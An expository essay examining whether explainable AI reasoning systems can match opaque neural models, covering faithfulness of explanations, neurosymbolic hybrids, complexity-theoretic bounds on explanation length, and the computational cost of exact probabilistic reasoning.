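# Whether High-Performance Explainable Reasoning Systems Can Be Built

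## The goal and the ways it could fail

An explainable reasoning system is an AI system that accompanies its answers with an account of its reasoning that people can follow and that accurately describes what the system did. Programmers have written such systems for small, well-defined problems for decades. The strongest AI models of 2026, however, are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights learned from data. Engineers call these models opaque, or black boxes, because people can't read the reasons for an answer directly from the weights. Nobody knows yet whether it is possible to build a system that reasons as well as the best opaque models and also gives accurate, readable explanations. People disagree about this partly because they mean different things by "explain" and "cannot".

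Much of the demand for explainable systems comes from people who have to answer for a decision. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, names medical diagnoses, loan applications and recommended jail sentences as cases where a system's output affects somebody's life. European Union law already requires explanations for some automated decisions. After an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision. The ruling requires an intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" (quoted by the data-protection site datenschutz-notizen),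 and on that wording an invented rationale would fail. An unreadable one would fail too, since merely handing over the algorithm does not satisfy the court, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*.

Safety researchers also want a way to hold a system to stated rules while it runs. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out that a penalty during training only encourages compliance, because the model can trade the penalty off against other gains. An explicit layer of rules can check each proposed action against a formal specification and reject any that violate it. Not everyone thinks explanations matter this much. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called explainability a "non-issue" in Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI*, and Marra and colleagues regard explanations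 as optional where people already have enough reason to trust a model.

### What counts as performance

What counts as performing "as well as the best opaque models" depends on the date. In November 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions, and 49.1% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0. An earlier OpenAI model had already scored close to the maximum on some of the hardest reasoning tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

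This standard is hard to meet partly because it changes as new models come out. Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2, scored 32.4% on the same coding benchmark, so a project that needs five years will be compared with the opaque models of five years from now. The standard is also broad, since a single model produced all of those Anthropic scores. A readable system that matched the best models at one job, such as checking insurance claims, would be worth having, but it would meet a much weaker goal than one that matched them across the full range of tasks. Anyone who claims that such a system is feasible or infeasible should specify which goal they mean.

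### What counts as an explanation

Phillips and colleagues define an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. The definition is deliberately loose, so even a false or unintelligible explanation qualifies. They add two separate requirements. An explanation should be "meaningful", or followable, which means that its intended audience understands it. It should also have "explanation accuracy", or faithfulness, which means that it correctly reflects how the system arrived at its output.

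An explanation is faithful if it truthfully describes how the system reached its answer, whether or not that answer is right. A system can give a false explanation for a correct diagnosis. It can also explain a wrong diagnosis faithfully, which is useful because a doctor can then find the mistake.

Faithfulness is hard to judge because false explanations can be convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and uses a thought experiment to show why user studies cannot measure faithfulness. Suppose a system "explains" its verdict on a text by highlighting random content words when the verdict is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct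 verdicts. Yet the highlights are false in every case, since none of the highlighted words or punctuation marks had any special part in the verdict.

Researchers test faithfulness against the model's behaviour. One method is to delete the words that an explanation marks as important and check whether the answer changes. Another, from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), measures whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For example, if a model refuses a loan and the explanation cites low income, an observer who has read it should be better at predicting the model's answer for the same applicant with twice the income.

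These tests measure degrees of faithfulness. The highest degree is what Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, call complete faithfulness. It requires that, for every input, a fixed program can compute the system's output probabilities to any desired precision from only the explanation and the input. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation method, which they call a "unicorn", and want researchers to ask instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task.

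The two demands also conflict. In an example from Phillips and colleagues, a neuroscience professor explains a finding in full technical detail to a colleague and much more simply to an undergraduate. The simple version is easier to follow but leaves out parts of what happened. The audience matters too. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical vocabulary may persuade a lay reader to accept a medical explanation whose reasoning a doctor would recognise as flawed.

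### Symbols, networks and ways of joining them

A symbolic system is a program that reasons over explicit facts and rules written in a formal language. Given the facts that Tom is Ann's parent and Ann is Eve's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it derives that Tom is Eve's grandparent. The derivation is itself a faithful explanation, since it lists exactly the facts and rule that produced the answer. But somebody has to write all the rules, and *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) notes that symbolic systems are brittle when information is incomplete and can need more computation than is feasible when the setting is complex.

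A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on numbers that represent an input, such as the pixels of an image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces a score $s_i$ for each possible answer, and the formula $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$ turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. During training, a program measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates how that error would change with each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can handle smudged digits and ambiguous sentences that hand-written rules would fail on, but no step in the arithmetic corresponds to a stated reason.

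A neurosymbolic hybrid uses both a neural network and explicit symbolic reasoning to produce its answer. The field of neurosymbolic AI covers more than these hybrids. Scaraggi and colleagues describe a well-known scale of six types, from conventional neural networks to a full fusion that, according to the scale's author, no existing system had reached. They add that the field has no universally accepted classification. For explanations, the important thing is where the rules are when the system answers.

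In one arrangement, a neural network passes symbols to a reasoner. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes a system by AI researcher Jiayuan Mao in which a network recognises objects in a scene and a symbolic program answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao says that a purely neural system needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, and that the hybrid needs a tenth as many. A person can inspect the symbols to see which objects the network identified and how the program used them.

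A language model can also call a symbolic tool. The Program-Aided Language model, for instance, turns a question into Python code, runs the code and puts the result back into ordinary language. The code is a true record of the calculation, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote that code and not some other. Similarly, a language model can use a proof checker, software that verifies every step of a formal proof. The checked proof shows why a theorem holds, but not how the model found the proof.

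The remaining arrangement uses rules only during training. Engineers add a penalty to the training error whenever the network's outputs break a logical formula, so the network learns to respect the formula most of the time. The rules are dropped after training, which leaves an ordinary network, perhaps a better one. Marra and colleagues observe that there is no symbolic reasoning to inspect when this network answers, so the method does little to explain the network's answers. Such systems are not hybrids by the definition above, though researchers usually count them as neurosymbolic.

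### Adding two handwritten digits

A small example shows what a hybrid's explanation contains. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) made this example standard in the field. The input is two images of handwritten digits, and the task is to give their sum. For each image, a network assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. This makes "This image is a 3" a neural predicate, a symbol whose probability comes from a network. A one-line rule then defines the sum as $a+b$ if the first image is $a$ and the second is $b$.

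Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.85 of being a 3, 0.10 of being a 5 and 0.05 of being an 8. It gives the second image 0.70 for a 5, 0.20 for a 3 and 0.10 for a 6. (The numbers are invented, and all other digits get zero.) If the two readings are independent, the probability of a pair is the product of its two parts:

| | second is 3 (0.20) | second is 5 (0.70) | second is 6 (0.10) |
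| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first is 3 (0.85) | sum 6: 0.170 | sum 8: 0.595 | sum 9: 0.085 |
| first is 5 (0.10) | sum 8: 0.020 | sum 10: 0.070 | sum 11: 0.010 |
| first is 8 (0.05) | sum 11: 0.010 | sum 13: 0.035 | sum 14: 0.005 |

Two cells give a sum of 8, so its probability is 0.595 + 0.020 = 0.615, the highest of any sum. In general

$$P(\text{sum}=8)=\sum_{d=0}^{8} p_1(d)\,p_2(8-d),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the network's probabilities for the two images. Adding up the probabilities of all the cases that satisfy a logical formula, as here, is called weighted model counting. The system can then print its explanation:

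> The sum is 8 (probability 0.615). The first image is a 3 (0.85), the second is a 5 (0.70), and 3 + 5 = 8. The reading "5, then 3" adds 0.02.

Anyone with the digit probabilities can recompute this answer by hand or correct it. If the second digit is plainly a 6, the user can set that probability to 1, and the answer becomes 9 with probability 0.85. A network trained to go straight from two images to a sum could not be checked or corrected this way. The explanation is faithful to the addition, but it does not show how the network identified the digits or arrived at 0.85. Marra and colleagues describe the same limit for this whole class of systems.

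During training, Manhaeve and colleagues gave their system the correct sums but not the correct digits. Suppose the correct sum is 8. The formula shows that $P(\text{sum}=8)$ rises by 0.70 for each unit of probability added to "the first image is a 3", by 0.20 for "the first image is a 5", and not at all for "the first image is an 8". The training step therefore pushes the network hardest towards reading a 3. This usually works, but without digit labels a network can learn wrong meanings for its symbols and still get its training answers right, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

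### Three meanings of "infeasible"

Someone who calls a high-performance explainable reasoning system infeasible may mean that it is impossible in principle, for any design and any budget. Only a proof could establish that. Suzuki and Wang offer a proof that no system can perform well in a complex environment and also have a completely faithful explanation that people can follow. The proof applies only to what its definitions cover. For example, a completely faithful explanation of the digit hybrid would have to cover how it gets from pixels to 0.85 as well as the addition, but some users need only the addition explained, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

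The system may also be possible in principle but require too much computation. Two images of digits have 100 possible readings, and twenty have $10^{20}$. For addition, a well-designed program can avoid listing them all, but no such shortcut is known for many other rules. Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, and no fast general method is known for problems in that class. Marra and colleagues warn against concluding from this that symbolic methods cannot scale, since approximate methods exist. Whether the computation is feasible depends on the problem and on how much error its users can accept.

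Another possible objection is that such systems are possible and affordable but will always trail well behind opaque models. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, "The bitter lesson", that methods that use raw data and computing power keep overtaking methods built on human insight. He told Scientific American that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". Critics of the essay cite cases like Stockfish, the best chess program, which pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. The objection is a forecast that no theorem will settle. It also needs an estimate of the lag, because a hospital might accept a readable system that was a year behind the best opaque one but refuse one that was ten years behind.

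A project can also fail while appearing to succeed, if its system matches the best opaque models but prints clear explanations that are false. Ordinary benchmarks will not catch this because they grade answers, not explanations. A readable design does not rule it out either, and Jacovi and Goldberg insist that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. Researchers had treated attention, the part of a network that sets how heavily it weighs each word of its input, as inherently interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that in high-stakes uses, a fluent but unfaithful explanation may mislead more than no explanation. In law, according to *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), such an explanation can give the appearance of principled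 reasoning while hiding biased or arbitrary patterns. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

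## Proofs about how long an explanation must be

Proofs about length come closest to showing that a high-performance explainable system is impossible in principle. They show that a very general predictor has to be a long program, and that a complete explanation of a system that performs well in a complex environment has to be a long text. Because people can read only so much, the importance of these results depends on how long the program or explanation has to be.

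### Complexity and log loss

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program prints it, so its complexity is small. Two million coin tosses almost certainly have no such program, and the shortest way to produce them is to list them. This is because there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program that short.

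The choice of programming language hardly affects an object's complexity. A fixed-length program can translate one language into another, so the object's complexities in the two languages differ by at most a constant. No algorithm can compute the complexity of every string, which is a more serious drawback. Mathematicians can prove inequalities about complexity but usually can't measure it. The proofs below also use conditional complexity, $C(y\mid x)$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs $y$ given $x$ as input.

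Log loss measures how well a system predicted what happened. If the system gave the correct answer $y$ a probability of $Q(y)$, its log loss is $-\log_2 Q(y)$ bits, so a system that is certain and right has a log loss of zero. The digit-adding hybrid gave the sum 8 a probability of 0.615 and the sum 9 a probability of 0.085. Its log loss is 0.70 bits if the correct sum is 8 and 3.56 bits if it is 9.

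Log loss and complexity are both expressed in bits, but they measure different things. *Algorithmic information theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a source that can send only two messages. Each transmission carries at most one bit of information, as measured by log loss, because the receiver only has to learn which message was sent. Yet each message could be a text of any complexity.

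### Powerful predictors are long programs

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) considered programs that read the first symbols of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must have a complexity of at least $n$, give or take a constant, even if it has unlimited time, memory and data.

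For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence on which every prediction is wrong. The procedure runs the predictor with no input and writes down the opposite of its prediction. It then runs the predictor on the symbols written so far, writes down the opposite of the new prediction, and continues. For example, if a predictor outputs 0 at first and afterwards repeats the last symbol it received, the procedure gives the very simple sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A program for the constructed sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for flipping symbols, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, the constructed sequence must have a complexity above $n$, so the predictor's own complexity must be about $n$ or more.

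Legg also showed that this bound is nearly exact. A predictor of complexity only slightly above $n$ can run all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel and base its predictions on one whose output matches the sequence so far.

A second theorem in the same paper limits what can be proved about such predictors. For any consistent set of axioms that can express statements of the form "program $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$", there is a value of $n$ beyond which no such statement can be proved, although infinitely many are true. If one could be proved for a large $n$, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes such a statement for that $n$, and output the predictor $p$. The search program needs to contain only the axioms, some fixed code and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. The predictor would therefore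 have a complexity of roughly $\log_2 n$, which for large $n$ contradicts the first theorem's requirement of about $n$. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and concludes that developing very general predictors must become mainly experimental.

These results rule out fewer readable systems than they might seem to. A complexity of 1,000 bits corresponds to a program of 125 eight-bit characters, which fits on two lines. Simple programs can also learn to predict many complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that starts with a random string of any finite length and then continues with 0s forever. Legg proved that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program produces the $n$th symbol in fewer than $2^n$ steps for all sufficiently large $n$. At the 300th symbol that limit is already about $10^{90}$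 steps, so any sequence that requires a long predictor is one that no physical computer could generate for long.

But that short predictor is useless in practice, because after 100 symbols it has to run more than $10^{30}$ programs for more than $10^{30}$ steps each. Legg points out that the first theorem still holds if the measure of complexity also counts computing time, because flipping a symbol takes almost no time. A predictor that is both short and fast will therefore always fail on some sequence that is simple and quick to compute. However, the proof constructs that sequence to defeat one particular predictor, and nothing suggests that medical records or loan applications are constructed that way.

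### Simple explanations of complex models

Legg's theorem is about the length of predictors, and a long program might have a short explanation. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) rules this out for perfect explanations. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for the original. An explanation that is simpler by more than a constant must give a different output from the original on at least one input. Otherwise it would be a shorter program for the same behaviour, and the original would be less complex than assumed. This result is nearly true by definition, and the one input might be something no user will ever enter.

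A large network can have low Kolmogorov complexity. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games without human data. Its trained network is large, but the rules of the game and the training procedure are simple to describe, so a short program could regenerate the whole network by repeating the training. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, that program is a complete account of AlphaZero, but people couldn't use it as an explanation, because reading it wouldn't tell them why AlphaZero prefers one move to another.

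### The theorem of Suzuki and Wang

Suzuki and Wang connect explanation length to performance. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ the correct output, and $Q(y\mid x)$ the probability the system gives to $y$. Let $e_x$ be a completely faithful explanation of the system's behaviour on $x$, so that a fixed program can compute from it the probability of every possible output. If the explanation has $|e_x|$ characters and each takes up to $L$ bits, then

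$$-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)\;+\;L\,|e_x|\;+\;2\log_2\bigl(L\,|e_x|+1\bigr)\;\ge\;C(y\mid x)+c.$$

The constant $c$ does not depend on the system, the input or the output. The inequality means that, apart from small terms, log loss plus the length of the explanation must be at least the complexity of the correct output given the input. The same inequality holds for averages over the inputs and outputs that occur in an environment.

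It follows that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The environment is complex, so that the average of $C(y\mid x)$ is large.
- The system performs well, so that its average log loss is small.
- The explanation is completely faithful.
- People can follow the explanation.

The last of these is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang use only one necessary condition for it, that the explanation must be short. They estimate that a person who read English day and night for a year would read about 4 billion bits. The weights of a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, take up 16 billion bits in a standard format. The weights and code together are a completely faithful explanation of such a model, but just reading them would take four years at that rate.

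The proof turns an explanation into a program that outputs the correct answer. A fixed program can recover the system's probabilities from the explanation, so the explanation already works as a program for those probabilities. Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, a standard method, then divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible output, with each segment as long as that output's probability. A binary number that falls safely inside the correct output's segment identifies that output. The number needs about $-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)$ digits, plus at most four more. Likely outputs need fewer digits because their segments are longer.

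Joining a fixed decoding program, the explanation, and the binary number gives a program that outputs $y$ when given $x$. Its length is the log loss plus the explanation length, plus a constant and a logarithmic term for marking where the explanation ends. The shortest program that does this can't be longer, so the inequality holds.

The proof does not establish that any real environment is complex. Suzuki and Wang concede that nobody can realistically compute the average complexity of one. They also concede that if somebody wrote a short program that captured the true relation between inputs and outputs, the average complexity would be small and the theorem would not be an obstacle. They doubt this will happen, because no program generated text well enough before large language models. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is an empirical guess rather than part of the proof.

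### How much the bound requires for one answer

An output's complexity can't be much greater than its length, because a program can always contain the output and print it. For a yes-or-no answer, the complexity is at most one bit plus a constant. The other constants in the inequality are much larger than this, so the bound doesn't constrain the explanation.

An answer of 1,000 plain English characters, at 7 bits each, has a complexity of at most about 7,000 bits. The inequality therefore requires at most about 1,000 characters of explanation, even from a system with no log loss, and reading them takes about a minute. If the system's log loss on the answer is 4,000 bits, the requirement falls to at most about 3,000 bits, or about 430 characters.

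The definition of complete faithfulness allows an explanation of that length to explain nothing. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, the text of its answer is a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour on that input, because a fixed program can assign probability 1 to that text and 0 to everything else. The definition allows this because it concerns only the probabilities of outputs, not the process that produces them. Suzuki and Wang note that if a system's internal values are counted as part of its output, the theorem covers them too.

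The bound would also be trivial if average complexity never exceeded the entropy of the environment, because log loss alone would then always satisfy the inequality. Entropy is the lowest average log loss that any system could achieve, and it is above zero when the correct output is partly a matter of chance. Suzuki and Wang's Proposition 7 shows that average complexity can exceed entropy by any amount. Their example has a single input and a single fixed answer, a long random string. The entropy is zero because the answer is fixed. A perfect system has no log loss, so its explanation must contain essentially the whole string. The example proves that the bound is nontrivial in some environments, but this one requires only memorising the string, so there is nothing else to explain.

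### One explanation for many questions

A complete explanation of a whole system has to cover every input. Suzuki and Wang observe that, up to a constant, it must be at least as long as the explanation for any single input. They do not work out what happens when it has to cover many questions together, but their inequality makes the calculation possible. Treat $m$ questions as one long input and the $m$ correct answers as one long output. The system's log losses add up over the questions, while the explanation $e$ of the whole system counts only once. Ignoring small terms,

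$$L\,|e|\;\ge\;C(y_1,\dots,y_m\mid x_1,\dots,x_m)\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log_2\frac{1}{Q(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

This can be a much stronger requirement. If a million yes-or-no questions have answers that follow no pattern, the full list of answers has a complexity of about a million bits. The bound requires nothing for any one of these questions alone, but a system that is certain and right about all of them needs a complete explanation of at least a million bits, or about 143,000 characters. If the system instead gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 and is right nine times out of ten, its average log loss is 0.47 bits per question, and the minimum falls to about 530,000 bits, or 76,000 characters.

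The requirement doesn't grow forever as the batch gets larger. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, an earlier survey by Grünwald and Vitányi, explains that average complexity can be far above entropy only when the probability distribution is itself complex. For a batch, this means the bound is never much more than the length of the shortest description of how the correct answers arise. That description is a few lines for adding two numbers, but presumably enormous for everything people write about, though nobody knows its length. The batch version is therefore a serious obstacle to completely explaining a general-purpose model, but almost no obstacle to explaining a narrow one.

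A system doesn't always need a long explanation to perform well in a very complex environment. Suzuki and Wang prove that a system with a short, completely faithful explanation can come as close as desired to the best possible log loss, although the full description of its environment is longer by any chosen amount. In their construction, the extra length describes a tiny shift of probability between two outputs, which hardly affects performance. How long an explanation must be depends on how much of the environment's complexity the system needs to answer well.

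### What the theorem leaves out

Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they treat only complete faithfulness. They leave it to others to measure partial faithfulness and to find bounds for it. So the theorem doesn't show how short an explanation could be if it had to be right about only 99% of a system's behaviour.

The theorem also ignores running time, so it probably sets the minimum length too low for explanations people can use. A short program counts as a short explanation even if it would take a billion years to run. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules determine how cells on a grid switch on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict everything from those rules, but one with limited power does better to learn which shapes emerge and how they move and interact, which takes longer to describe than the rules. People have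 very limited computing power, so an explanation they can use may need to be much longer than the shortest one.

### A readable program might exist and be too hard to find

The theorems are about whether an explanation of a given length exists, not how hard it is to find. Some AI safety writers argue separately, in defence of neural networks, that a readable program matching a network may well exist but could be far harder to find than the network is to train.

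Many neural networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It is easy to show that any such network has an exactly equivalent decision tree, a branching series of tests, but the tree may be extremely large. On many tasks, a method that learns decision trees directly from data would not find that tree in any realistic amount of time.

This is partly because training can improve a network in small steps, whereas changing one character of an ordinary program usually breaks it and reveals little about what would have worked better. A search through programs therefore has to try many candidates, and there are more than $10^{30}$ programs of only 100 bits.

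Cryptography shows that a short program can exist and still be hard to find. A pseudorandom generator expands a short secret key into a long string. The string has low complexity, because a short program containing the key prints it. But as Finzi and colleagues explain, cryptographers believe that some generators produce output that no reasonably fast algorithm can tell from true randomness without the key. A neural network couldn't learn to predict such a string either, so the example doesn't show that networks are easier to find than readable programs.

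The evidence for that stronger claim is historical. Engineers spent decades building specialised systems for translation, speech and images, and networks then overtook them within a few years. Defenders of networks add that evolution also produced intelligence from large numbers of simple, similar units. This point is weaker because evolution works by small changes unguided by any understanding, so its results tell us little about what a deliberate designer could find.

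Chess suggests that writing a readable system can be only moderately harder than training a network. For years, programs played very well using readable rules that programmers wrote for judging positions, though writing the rules was slower than training the networks that later replaced them. Training can also find the algorithm, leaving people to translate it into readable form. Researchers have recovered the algorithms that some small networks learned, but nobody has yet done this for an entire large language model. Defenders of networks expect this to be hard because a model that predicts all human writing has to hold a great deal of knowledge about the world, and any other design that predicted it equally well would have to hold much the same. The batch calculation supports them on this point, since it traces the length to the subject matter and not the type of model.

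### Long explanations that people read in parts

Suzuki and Wang assume that people cannot follow an excessively long explanation, whatever it contains. They consider one objection, that a long but repetitive text might be easy to follow, and reply that a short program could replace such a text. But a text can be long, free of repetition and still easy to use. Programmers maintain codebases that none of them has read in full, and people look things up in encyclopedias without memorising them. The million yes-or-no answers are an extreme case. Reading the whole list would take about two hours, but if the questions are numbered, a person can find any one answer in seconds.

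This works only if the parts are separate enough. Somebody who reads one module of a program has to trust that the rest won't change what it does, and that trust is often misplaced. It is an open question whether the knowledge inside a powerful AI system can be divided into parts that are separate enough. Proposals for readable world models, which would store a system's knowledge apart from the agent that uses it, depend on the answer. A theorem about total length can't settle the question, because a tangled program and a well-organised one can have the same complexity.

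Many users need only part of a system explained, as with the addition in the digit hybrid. Rao argues that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate in one region of inputs. A bank could explain how its system treats applicants with similar incomes and debts without describing how it treats everybody else. Suzuki and Wang mention another option, replacing the system with a simpler one that people can explain completely. This would lose some accuracy, and only experiments can measure how much. Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations will never be completely faithful. But an incomplete explanation can still be true. The bank's explanation could be correct about every applicant it covers while leaving out most of the system's behaviour.

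## The computing cost of exact reasoning

Readable systems may also perform poorly because they take too long to run, an older concern that the theorems about explanation length don't cover. Levesque and Brachman (1985) argued in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that the more a formal language can express, the harder it can be to reason correctly in it.

A more expressive language often lets people leave details unspecified. If a database lists Bob as Ann's brother, a program can answer questions about her brother by looking him up. In a more expressive language, people can also state that Ann's brother is either Bob or Carl, and the program then has to consider both cases. In lecture slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) noted that 30 either-or statements can produce about a billion combinations. In *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description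 Languages* (1984), they had found that the amount of computation needed for one common kind of inference was "perilously sensitive" to small changes in the language.

### From satisfiability to undecidability

Suppose a clinic has three rules for a shift. Ann or Ben must be present, Cara must be present if Ann is, and Ben and Cara can't both be present. Deciding whether any combination of staff obeys all three rules is a satisfiability problem. Two of the eight possible combinations obey them: Ann with Cara, and Ben alone. Each additional staff member doubles the number of combinations. Satisfiability is NP-complete. This means a proposed solution is easy to check, and a fast method for finding solutions would also solve a huge range of other problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe no method is fast in every case.

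Now suppose that Ann turns up with probability 0.9, Ben with 0.4 and Cara with 0.5, each independently. The probability that the staff who turn up obey the rules is

$$0.9\times0.6\times0.5\;+\;0.1\times0.4\times0.5\;=\;0.29.$$

This is weighted model counting again. It is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any satisfiability problem. Counting is harder than satisfiability because a program has to account for every solution, not just find one. Each of the clinic's rules mentions only two people. With rules like that, a program can quickly find out whether a solution exists, however many people there are, but counting the solutions is still #P-hard.

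First-order logic adds the words "every" and "some", and it is undecidable, which means no program can always work out whether a statement follows from a set of rules. Take the rules that everybody has a parent and that parents are older than their children. A simple program checking whether anybody is older than themselves can try Ann, then her parent, then her grandparent, and never stop. A better program would detect the pattern, but every program fails on some question of this kind. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) notes that hybrids usually avoid the problem by replacing "every person" with a separate copy of the rule for each person on a finite list. A rule about any three people then becomes a million rules for a list of 100.

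All these results are about the worst case. Levesque and Brachman accepted that a reasoning program might do well on most questions, and that a mathematician might be willing to wait months for the answer to an open problem. But a robot that has to find its umbrella can't wait, and they thought it irresponsible to give it a reasoner whose typical behaviour nobody could characterise. Doyle and Patil argued that this didn't justify restricting languages. In a review of *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, Lowd (2003) summarises their argument as saying that a system's usefulness depends on more than the computation its worst query requires. Satisfiability solvers now handle problems with millions of variables, according to Marra and colleagues, which gives Doyle and Patil some support.

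### Adding long numbers

The digit-adding hybrid shows why exact reasoning seems to need too much computation to be practical. Two $N$-digit numbers have $10^{2N}$ possible readings, which is $10^{30}$ for 15-digit numbers. A computer that checked a billion readings a second would need about 30 trillion years to check them all.

Almost all of this work is unnecessary, because the columns of an addition affect each other only through a carry of 0 or 1. Let $f_k(c)$ be the probability that the $k$ rightmost columns produce the correct digits of a given sum and pass on a carry of $c$. Then

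$$f_k(c')=\sum_{a+b+c\,=\,s_k+10c'} p_k(a)\,q_k(b)\,f_{k-1}(c),$$

where $s_k$ is the sum's digit in column $k$, and $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the network's probabilities for the two digits above it. The calculation starts with a carry of 0. Each column has $10\times10\times2=200$ combinations of two digits and a carry, so 15 columns take about 3,000 steps. The result is exactly the probability that all $10^{30}$ readings would have given.

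For example, suppose the network reads the first number as 28 (probability 0.9) or 23 (0.1). It reads the second number's first digit as 3 (0.7) or 4 (0.3), and its last digit as 5 (0.8) or 0 (0.2). The sum can be 63 in two ways. If the last digits are 8 and 5, which has probability $0.9\times0.8=0.72$, they add to 13 and carry 1, so the second number's first digit must be 3. If they are 3 and 0, which has probability $0.1\times0.2=0.02$, nothing is carried, so that digit must be 4. The probability that the sum is 63 is therefore $0.72\times0.7+0.02\times0.3=0.51$.

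Structure in a problem can thus remove the explosion, which is the standard reply to doubts about how much computation exact reasoning needs. But somebody has to find the structure and write rules that use it. *A Fast Convoluted Story* (2024) describes two usual ways of encoding the task, one with a lookup table for whole numbers and one with a carry. DeepProbLog, the general-purpose hybrid system of Manhaeve and colleagues, does not find the shortcut by itself. In *A-NeSI*, Van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022) found that its running time rose about a hundredfold with each extra digit, just as the number of readings does.

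Multiplication has no known shortcut of this kind. A fast way to compute the probability of any given product would also be a fast way to factor large numbers, because one could fix a factor's digits one at a time and check whether the probability stayed above zero. Some widely used encryption depends on factoring being hard.

### Compiling rules into circuits

Many exact systems compile their rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. For the clinic, the circuit multiplies the probabilities within each permitted combination and adds the two results, as in the calculation that gave 0.29. Multiplying is valid only if the parts share no variables, and adding only if the alternatives can't both be true. The compiler has to rearrange the rules until both conditions hold. This rearrangement is the #P-hard step. The system can then reuse the circuit for every new input, and each evaluation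 takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

Computing exact answers may require an enormous circuit. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) reports circuits of 776 nodes for adding one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two-digit numbers and 1,015,867 for three-digit numbers. The last figure is just above the $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ possible pairs of numbers, so the compiler apparently listed the pairs instead of adding digit by digit and carrying.

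Graphics processors are also poorly suited to circuits. They are fast when they apply one operation to thousands of numbers at once, but each gate in a circuit takes its inputs from scattered places. Some earlier researchers concluded that circuits were too sparse to run efficiently on these chips. The KLay software sorts the gates into layers that each depend only on the layer below, merges duplicates and computes each layer all at once.

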